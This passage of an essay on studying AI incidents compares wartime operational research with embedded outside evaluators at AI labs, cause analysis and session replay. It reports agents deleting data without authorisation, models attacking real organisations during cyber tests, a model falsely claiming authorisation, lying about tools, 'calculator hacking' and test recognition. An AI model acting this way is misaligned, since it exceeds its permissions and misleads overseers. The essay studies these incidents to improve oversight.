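Finally, the group discussed ideas freely among themselves before releasing any conclusions. Morse and Kimball compared the group's boundary to a "semipermeable membrane", which let data in but let out only the group's considered opinion. They worried that officers who saw scientists trying out and attacking each other's theories would become confused or suspicious. But the group also checked that its reports did not conflict with military doctrine or "criticize unduly certain military actions". Such checks may have preserved the commanders' trust, but they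 would be a serious fault in someone whose job was to tell the public how well a company was doing.

### Better reports from the field

Analysts in the field improved the crews' reports because they knew which facts the later calculations would need. They tried to make the reports complete, quick to reach headquarters and as "painless" as possible to fill in. They could also tell when local conditions made some of the information unreliable, which headquarters might not have noticed.

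Suppose staff report the coding agent's unauthorised deletions on a form that asks what happened and how much damage it did. If the form doesn't ask whether the confirmation prompt was on, nobody can compare the deletion rates with and without it, however many reports come in. An analyst who sat with the programmers could have the software automatically record the prompt setting, the agent's permissions and the transcript, so that programmers only had to write one sentence. The analyst might also learn that many of one team's reported deletions are harmless because the team empties its test folder every night.

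In the First World War, scientists who got close enough to see the details of the fighting ended up taking part in it. Aircraft made observation easier in the Second World War, because an analyst could wait at the airbase and question the crews when they landed. Observing AI agents is easier still if the logs are complete, but Morse and Kimball would have wanted analysts to do some of the work too, since they expected them to fly in the bomber or shop in the store they were studying. An analyst who has never used the coding agent to meet a deadline may not understand why people turn off its safeguards.

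### Vannevar Bush's objection

Vannevar Bush did not want operational research in the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which he ran, although it seemed to belong there because the office developed weapons for the American forces. *OR, DevOps, and LFI*, which draws on the historian Erik Rau, quotes his reasoning. Bush's organisation developed equipment and the analysts judged its performance, and he wrote that "the two points of view do not, I believe, often mix to advantage". He also feared that close ties to military operations would let the armed forces interfere with his scientists' work, though he had nothing against operational research itself.

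Demand for analysts eventually grew so strong that Bush gave way and created an Office of Field Service within his own organisation. He wanted to protect the developers from the military, while Morse and Kimball wanted to protect the analysts from the developers. The compromise suggests that where analysts work and who receives their findings matter more than which organisation employs them.

The company that trains an AI model often also runs it, so the two roles are harder to separate. The people training the next model need to know how the current one fails. But if they also control what the analysts investigate, they can steer the analysts away from embarrassing questions without suppressing any findings.

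### METR's access to Anthropic

Some outside researchers now work inside AI companies as embedded analysts. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access" to narrow the gap between outsiders' understanding of its systems and its own. Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture.

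Syzov reports the terms of METR's arrangement with Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments of the company's risks, practices and incidents. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

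Shortly before this, METR had much less freedom. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the Risk Report, and Anthropic could veto publication. It did not use the veto or redact anything, but readers had to take into account that it could have.

### What METR learned and what Anthropic removed

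METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a detailed example of what such access can produce. It covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but a study of incidents would raise many of the same problems of access and publication.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, with effort equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3.

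Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was not false, but it conveyed more confidence than the private one. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed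 the company's early warning threshold.

For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, a much broader right than the one in the October announcement. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny notes that the removed evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern, especially for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly.

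Readers still lose a lot from the redactions because, according to METR, much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers lose little by relying on an honest expert's description of clear evidence, but when experts could interpret the evidence differently, readers need to see it to test the expert's interpretation.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion about how the company divided its computing between safety work and making models more capable. Dropping a check can do more harm than redaction, since nobody knows what the assessors would have found.

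Studies of incidents may need fewer redactions than studies of research progress. A transcript of an agent deleting files reveals little about how a company trained it, although it may contain customer data or details that would help an attacker. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* supports this. It assessed the risk of misaligned behaviour by agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. Apart from exceptions that METR marked in the text, the companies redacted nothing that was important to its conclusions.

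### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026. In November the company said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers; Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings; and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

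The table compares the four pilots with METR's work at Anthropic.

| Assessor | What it studies | What it can see | Does it cover incidents in real use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, safety practices and incidents | Roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Yes |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Only in OpenAI's internal use |
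| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems in training, using models' internal workings | The internals of the models it analyses | Not a stated aim |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Versions of the model from that run, records of its training and tests, and monitoring records | Not in the first phase |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | No |

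None of OpenAI's pilots covers what its products do for customers. Apollo Research's pilot comes closest to studying incidents, because one of the claims it will check is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months.

All four assessors can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors describe them publicly. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but there is less reason to delay a count of past incidents.

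The individual agreements add other limits. Apollo Research can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose this and explain how the lack of confirmation limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

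Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week visit starting in early December. OpenAI pays for computing but not for the assessors' time, and it must approve the staff whom Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access during the visit and will report what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap because a company's staff may use a new model for months before customers can. The complete findings will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group outside the company's management will see them.

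The assessors' contact with staff is too restricted by wartime standards. Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

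These restrictions matter because the assessor may not know what to ask for. An engineer might mention over lunch that one group runs its agents through an older system that nobody monitors. An assessor who can request only named documents from named people would probably never hear about it.

### Serving a commander or informing the public

A wartime analyst and the commander both wanted to sink more submarines, so the commander had reason to act on a report that the depth charges were badly set. An AI company also wants fewer incidents, but it has to sell products, avoid lawsuits and worry about competitors. An outside assessor has to help the public judge the company, even when the company would prefer not to be judged.

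Of the present arrangements, Goodfire's is in one way the most like wartime operational research, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work. That is a fair objection if the purpose is independent assessment, but it wouldn't be for an operational research group, which exists to help the people it studies. Goodfire differs from such a group mainly in advising the people who build the models rather than those who run them.

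An internal team can read a transcript as soon as a monitor flags it, without negotiating access, and it knows which engineer to call. Staff may also tell it about mistakes they would not want in a public report. When Anthropic searched its cybersecurity tests in July, its staff identified the first three incidents within a day.

The disadvantage is that an internal team may interpret weak evidence too favourably. METR (2026) found an example in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about whether a model could automate research, and its summary counted a missing response as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and framing. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

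Outsiders can also find faults that insiders miss. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, describes two three-week exercises to find weaknesses in companies' monitoring of their internal agents. One METR employee tested part of Anthropic's system, and another tested OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has fixed those that affected systems in use, though METR has not verified this. Outsiders can also help indirectly. Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in while gathering records for METR.

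Outsiders need to work inside the company to get such results. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can check those procedures by testing the model alone.

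But working inside a company can compromise an assessor's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre it works from also hosts some of those companies' staff. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free. During the November assessment, one team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and arranged for a colleague who had no such conflict to review that person's work.

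Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's authority. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot end an examination because it dislikes the result. METR acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access. The argument that METR does not judge independently is weaker, because METR has published several findings inconvenient for Anthropic. However, those findings are evidence about METR rather than about the arrangement, and a more timid assessor with the same arrangement might produce none.

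The wartime practice of rotating staff therefore needs care. Morse and Kimball rotated people within a group that had one employer and one aim. An assessor who moves to the company under assessment brings useful knowledge, but the prospect of such a job may influence the assessment beforehand. OpenAI's rules for its pilots address this problem with "cool off periods".

Even a fully independent assessor may not be enough if only the verdict is public. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers cannot develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgements, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. Wartime secrecy caused a similar problem for operational research. Morse and Kimball, whose book was first published in classified form, noted that most scientists and military officers had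 not appreciated the methods during the war because no information was freely available. They also warned that commercial secrecy could be just as strict, and that many instructive cases would never appear in print.

The best arrangement for AI incidents is probably an internal group combined with outside assessors. The internal group would work with the people who run the system, look for causes and propose changes. The outside assessors would check that group's work, choosing for themselves which logs to sample and which staff to interview, and would publish their methods, the counts and any limits on what they saw. A board committee or regulator could read evidence too sensitive to publish. The two groups should remain separate, because staff who expect their words to appear in a public report may stop admitting mistakes. Apollo's rule about employee conversations partly solves this problem,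 since an assessor can use a private remark as a lead and then look for evidence that can be published.

### Companies that use other developers' models

Most organisations that run AI agents did not train the models behind them. A bank that uses a bought model to answer customers cannot inspect how the model was trained, and may not see its full reasoning. But the bank can keep records of the conversations, the agent's actions and the customers' complaints. It also controls the agent's instructions and permissions, and decides when a person must approve an action. The bank may be unable to explain why the model misbehaves, but it can find out when this happens and change how it uses the model.

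Morse and Kimball thought few civilian groups would need an elaborate field organisation, but that each group should still answer directly to the executive in charge of the operation. At the bank, that executive is the manager of customer service. The analyst should not report to the department that chose the product, because it may want to defend its choice. The analyst should also spend time with the staff who take over when the agent fails, since they know which complaints never reach the official records.

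Morse and Kimball recommended that the American forces send the first examples of new equipment to units that had an analyst nearby. A company could do the same by introducing a new agent first in the department where its analyst works. When it signs the contract, it could also ask for logs that it can keep and search, notice before the developer changes the model, and a named person who will investigate its incident reports.

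A small company would still have too few incidents for statistical analysis. At the invented rate of 300 incidents per million sessions, a firm with 2,000 sessions a month would expect about seven a year, and might notice only two or three. Its analyst could read each one closely but could not tell whether a change of tactics had made incidents rarer. Fifty such firms would together have about 30 a month. A trade association or the model's developer could act as the central group, give all the firms the same reporting form and send back what it learned. Nobody could order the firms to take part, so the form would have to be very easy to fill in.

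## How can the cause of an AI incident be found?

An analyst who reads the record of one incident can learn that a failure is possible and trace how it happened. After an unauthorised deletion, for example, the analyst may infer from the transcript that the coding agent mistook live data for test output. But the programmer, the job, the instructions or the model version might have contributed to that mistake. To find out which did, the analyst needs to compare many sessions or run the same session many times.

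Outsiders usually have less information about an incident. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, observe that people outside a company seldom know an incident's exact cause. They therefore relied on experts to infer likely technical causes from cases in the AI Incident Database. Many public accounts that METR reviewed for its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, also contained too little information to interpret easily.

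### Three kinds of cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors are features that stay the same from one use to the next, such as the training data, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the ordinary code that connects a model to its tools). Contextual factors are the task, the tools and the information available in a particular use. Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent observed its inputs, understood them, chose what to do or carried it out. The term refers to visible flaws in behaviour and does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

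System factors make an incident more likely, the context sets it off, and the cognitive error comes last. Each possible cause points to a record that could confirm it or rule it out. For the deleted folder, an analyst might draw up this list:

| Possible cause | Group | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt tells the agent to tidy up after tests | System | System prompt and its history of changes |
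| The scaffolding cut off a file listing, so the model never received the line marking the folder as live data | System | Inputs and outputs of the scaffolding |
| The programmer asked the agent to "clear out whatever is breaking the test" | Contextual | The programmer's prompt |
| The agent had permission to delete files it did not need | Contextual | Tool permissions, and the folder's state before and after |
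| The model received the warning about live data but overlooked it | Cognitive (observation) | The model's full input and written reasoning |
| The agent took the folder for temporary test output | Cognitive (understanding) | Written reasoning and actions |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Ezell and colleagues accept that the groups overlap and want analysts to use whichever label helps them find a repair. The developer can fix the scaffolding, the operator can narrow the permissions, and the programmer can write a clearer request.

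Without the records, different causes can look the same. In 2025 researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues used public information to identify probable causes in all three groups. However, they could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the command hidden in the email from a user's request, or had recognised the command as malicious and obeyed it anyway. They also could not judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

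### Fault trees and Leveson's systems approach

Engineers in older industries often analyse accidents with a fault tree. They put the accident at the top and work down through the events that could produce it, joining them with "and" where all are necessary and "or" where any one is enough. For the coding agent, permanent data loss might require a wrong deletion command, no confirmation prompt and no backup. If these conditions occur independently in 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10 and 1 in 20 sessions, the agent permanently destroys data in 1 in 200,000 sessions.

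The events in a fault tree may not be independent. If every team without backups has also switched off the prompt, the figure is 1 in 20,000, ten times as high as it would be if the two were independent. A fault tree also works best when each part either functions or fails, and an AI incident can happen without any part failing. The agent may follow an ambiguous request, the permission system may allow what the manager set it to allow, and the programmer may break no rule.

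Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed an accident model that suits such cases better. STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as a problem of control. Whoever controls a process needs information about it, an accurate understanding of how it behaves and a means of changing it, and accidents happen when these are inadequate. In the accompanying investigation method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), investigators map the controls around the event, including the people and organisations involved. They then ask why each failed to prevent it and why people's decisions made sense to them at the time.

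A CAST analysis of the deletion would therefore examine much more than the agent. Suppose the programmer had switched off the confirmation prompt because it appeared forty times a day. Suppose also that the manager did not know a quarter of sessions ran without the prompt, because no report included that figure, and that the monitor missed the deletion because it checked only for deletions outside the project folder. The analyst would need organisational records as well as transcripts to discover this. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends keeping records of changes made after release, assumptions about risk, and how staff approve decisions or raise concerns.

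Part of Anthropic's September report on its models' break-ins addresses the same sort of question as CAST, though the report does not use that method. While training Claude Mythos 5, the company had tried exercises that teach a model to accept failure when a task is impossible. It had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, and staff found a version trained without them much more usable. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers that decision a mistake, and an investigator who looked no further than the open internet connection would have missed it.

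An investigator using CAST can nearly always find another control that might have prevented the event, but the method does not measure how much difference each control would have made.

### Running the incident again

Analysts can sometimes replay an AI incident. They run the system again from a recorded point before the incident to see how often the behaviour recurs and what changes it. Wartime analysts, by contrast, could never repeat an attack on a submarine to see what would have happened with a different depth setting.

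*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that labelling a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. It cites a project that used a language model to sort failures in more than 3,100 agent runs into seven categories without resuming any of the runs partway through. The paper argues that to support a causal claim, researchers should replay the run with the same agent from the same saved state, changing only the part of its history proposed as the cause.

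The analyst begins by restoring the recorded state. For the coding agent, this means the same model version, settings and instructions, the conversation up to the chosen point, and an isolated copy of the files, so that a second deletion does no harm. The restored state has to match the original. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a method for testing explanations of agent failures, repeats every recorded action and checks that each result matches the original exactly before it changes anything. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines which reconstructed runs are good enough for later analysis.

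If a rerun starts after the agent has decided to clear the folder, better instructions may come too late to help. Rerunning the whole task avoids this, but according to *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), full reruns are expensive and can diverge for reasons unrelated to the change being tested.

Next, the analyst reruns the session many times without changing anything, because a language model's output varies from run to run. The analyst then changes one factor, reruns the session as many times again, and compares the rates. Suppose the agent deletes the folder in 30 of 200 reruns under the original instructions and in 6 of 200 under clearer ones. The rates are 15% and 3%, a difference of 12 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

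√(0.15 × 0.85 / 200 + 0.03 × 0.97 / 200) ≈ 0.028

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 6.5 to 17.5 points. The clearer instructions almost certainly help in this situation, but they do not remove the danger.

An engineer who changed the instructions, reran the session once and saw no deletion would have learned almost nothing, because the agent leaves the folder alone 85% of the time under the old instructions. Twenty reruns of each version would also be too few. If the agent deleted the folder three times under the old instructions and once under the new, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in the deletion rate would run from about −8 to +28 percentage points, which includes zero.

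The unchanged reruns also help avoid mistaking a lucky success for evidence that a step caused the failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) holds a step responsible for a failure if at least one of several replacements for it leads to success. Suppose an agent would succeed in 20% of reruns by luck. If five replacements had no effect, at least one would still succeed 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), and the method would wrongly identify the step as the cause. ReplayRCA avoids this by comparing each replacement with a "placebo", which keeps the agent's original action but goes through the same restoring and rerunning.

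Blackett's variational method estimates the effect of changing one factor at a time, and replaying a job lets investigators do this as a controlled experiment. Both groups of runs use the same job, files and model, so a difference between the groups cannot be due to one having messier jobs.

The analyst should sometimes change two factors together, because their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made one of OpenAI's models excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the problem might have come from a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. If the analyst tests many changes, about one in twenty of those with no effect will appear to matter at the 95% level, so the analyst should run a fresh set of replays for any that look promising.

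Rerunning one incident more times narrows the interval only for that incident. The 15% is the chance of a deletion once the agent has reached this point, which it may rarely do, and the clearer instructions might not prevent a deletion that began differently. An analyst who wants a rule for the whole company should replay twenty different incidents ten times each rather than one incident two hundred times.

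### Replays of Anthropic's break-ins

Anthropic used replay to investigate why its models had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Claude Opus 4.7 had written that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway. It might have given too little weight to the fact that the company was real, or assumed that the exercise authorised the attack. Researchers edited the transcript to test both explanations.

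| Change to the transcript | Reruns in which the model acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | about 69% |
| Added a registration record of an established business | about 67% |
| Added a banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted | about 23%, nearly all only reading pages or data |
| Added a note to the model prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but evidence that the attack was unauthorised made a large difference. For this model, stating the limits of the task would therefore work better than explaining that the internet is real.

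The replays also undermined the natural explanation that Claude Mythos 5 acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation, as it kept saying in the transcript. Researchers added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing a malicious package. The share of reruns in which it acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the signs. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live system stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of reruns.

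In another experiment, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing in the transcript, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. An operator might therefore repeat important limits just before risky actions instead of relying on one instruction at the start.

Replay is just as useful for near misses, because the analyst can find out whether a good outcome was luck. Anthropic's internal research model ended its attack after recognising a real company's name, but when researchers reran it from that point, it backed down within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. They also reran it from the point where its assigned target had shut down, this time telling it that it could end an impossible task without penalty, and it gave up within four turns every time.

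These experiments were less exact than replaying a coding session on a copy of its files. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the responses of the outside systems. The transcripts already contained misbehaviour, which may have made the model more likely to misbehave again, and language models did most of the grading. Anthropic trusts comparisons between versions of a transcript more than the individual rates, because a grader's errors should affect both versions similarly.

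Replay cannot test a cause that lies in training, because testing it requires training another model. To test the effect of exercises it had left out of Mythos 5, Anthropic took a partly trained version and trained it with more of them. It then compared this model with the released one in 60 simulated runs each. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the median score was 2 for the model trained with more of the exercises and 4 for the released model. Few operators could afford such an experiment, so most will have to rely on the developer to test causes of this kind.

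### Rerunning real conversations on a new model

Researchers can also find problems before release by keeping the conversations fixed and changing the model. OpenAI takes conversations with an existing model, removes a reply and has the new model write another. The company described an early form of this method in December 2025 as "production evaluations" and now calls it deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, tested how well the results predicted what models did after release.

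The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed by software. A language model graded the new replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, and later graded real conversations with the released model in the same way. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release. The table gives four of the results per 100,000 replies.

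| Behaviour | Previous model (GPT-5.2), actual | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 2 | 35 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several models, equivalent to predicting 15 or 6.7 when the true rate is 10. The method predicted the rise in lying about tools very well. Its worst failure was in predicting calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted a large fall, but the rate tripled and ended up 21 times as high as predicted.

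In the 13 comparable cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times. Prompts that had provoked bad behaviour in the past, which are part of OpenAI's usual tests, did so 7 times. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor worked about as well as the simulation overall. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better where rates changed a lot, with the closer estimate for 8 of 11 behaviours. A forecast is most valuable for those behaviours, though a developer cannot know in advance which ones they will be.

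Williams and colleagues found the source of their largest errors by rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. A faithful simulation would have reproduced the real rate of each behaviour, but for some behaviours it did not. The largest errors therefore came mainly from how they ran the model rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect set-up, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Investigators replaying an incident can make the same check by rerunning ordinary sessions unchanged and comparing the resulting rates with those in deployment.

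The simulation can also uncover problems that nobody has thought to measure. An automated search of the simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before it reached users in GPT-5.1, although the researchers established this only afterwards. However, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Outside researchers can try a weaker version of this work without private records. Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations.

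### When a replay is impossible or misleading

Many incidents cannot be replayed because too little of the record remains. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing by default. If a customer's incident went unnoticed for 72 days, as the false police tip did, a record kept for 30 days would already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can make purchases.

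The model involved may also no longer be available, because developers often replace models. Rerunning the incident on the successor can show whether the problem persists, but not what caused the original incident. An operator that buys access to a model cannot keep its own copy, so it should replay serious incidents promptly or secure later access to the old version in its contract.

The outside systems an agent uses are harder to preserve than text. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) notes that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services limit how precisely researchers can compare reruns. OpenAI addresses this by having a language model imitate the tools. In a test on internal coding sessions, a second model saw pairs of real and simulated sessions and tried to pick the real one. It initially chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time.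 This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Even a convincing simulation could still be wrong about the tool response that mattered to the incident.

A replay cannot restore the people involved to their earlier state. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's replies in a finished conversation and then replays the user's later messages as recorded, though the user might have answered the new reply differently. Similarly, a replay could show how often the coding agent proposes a deletion, but not how often a tired programmer would approve it.

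A model's own account of why it acted as it did is weak evidence. Anthropic interrupted the Opus 4.7 transcript to ask whether the model had authorisation, and it answered yes 75% of the time. When researchers asked who had granted it, the model admitted every time that its actions were not permitted. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the question included a promise that the answer would stay private. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its newer methods, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. It is safest to treat a model's explanation as a hypothesis to test by replay.

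Finally, a model may recognise a replay as a test and behave differently. Reruns of real conversations seem to reduce this problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of conventional tests. Scenarios built from scratch are harder to interpret. In Anthropic's simulated version of the break-ins, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, but in every one of those runs it had described the surroundings or the people in them as fake, which was true of the simulation but not of the original incident.

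## How quickly do findings change the system, and do the changes work?

Replaying an incident can identify a change that would have prevented it, but users remain at risk until the operator makes that change. After an incident occurs, somebody detects it, analysts diagnose the cause, the operator changes the system, and new data show whether the change worked. At some point the operator also discloses the incident to the people it affected and to others who might have the same problem.

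Measuring each stage separately helps an operator decide where to save time. Suppose one fault in the invented company's coding agent causes 10 incidents a day. The company takes 30 days to detect the fault, 5 to diagnose it and 2 to change the agent's permissions, so the fault causes about 370 incidents. Halving diagnosis time would prevent 25 of them, while halving detection time would prevent 150. This company should improve its monitoring before it hires more investigators.

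The stages do not always happen in this order. An operator can switch an agent off before anyone knows why it failed, and an outsider may disclose an incident before the operator detects it.

### Delays in ordinary service failures

Companies that sell AI as a cloud service already measure some of these stages, mainly for failures such as crashes and slow responses. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in the AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents reported by the AI services' monitors, compared with 3.8% for the other services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many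 of the monitors from other kinds of service, so the gap may have narrowed since.

Engineers dealt with incidents faster when a monitor, rather than a person, reported them. A monitor's alert usually names the failing service and often links to a troubleshooting guide, so it tends to reach the right team. Staff had to reassign 14.3% of the AI incidents that people reported, compared with about 9% of those from monitors. But users often report poor answers, which are harder to diagnose than a crash, so better monitors might save less time than this comparison suggests. Overall, AI incidents took about 70% longer to bring under control than incidents in other services. Microsoft does not disclose the actual times.

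In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) studied 156 high-severity incidents between April and June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. Automated checks detected 74% of them before a customer complained. But a quarter of April's incidents took engineers more than about 32 hours from onset to bring under control, and a quarter of May's took more than about 49 hours.

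Engineers often restored the service without repairing the underlying fault. In Chen and colleagues' sample of serious incidents, code bugs caused 21.5%, but code changes resolved only 7.6%. Engineers resolved 15.2% by returning to an earlier version of the software or its settings, and 22.4% with improvised measures such as blocking one abusive user. Another 19.7% ended on their own. In the later study, engineers took no action beyond monitoring in 48% of incidents. When an incident would have ended anyway, engineers can easily credit a repair that did nothing.

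Model misbehaviour is likely to take longer to detect than these failures. A crash produces an error code within seconds, but a flattering answer or an unauthorised website visit can look like normal operation.

### What an operator can change

Most of the available changes do not require a new model. The speeds in this table are rough and depend on the size of the service.

| Change | Time to take effect | Possible side effects |
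|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the agent or cut its access | Minutes | Useful work stops, and users may turn to tools that nobody monitors |
| Make a monitor more sensitive | Minutes | False alarms delay the review of real incidents, and counts stop being comparable with earlier months |
| Alter instructions or permissions | Hours | The agent may get worse at unrelated tasks, and users may demand exceptions |
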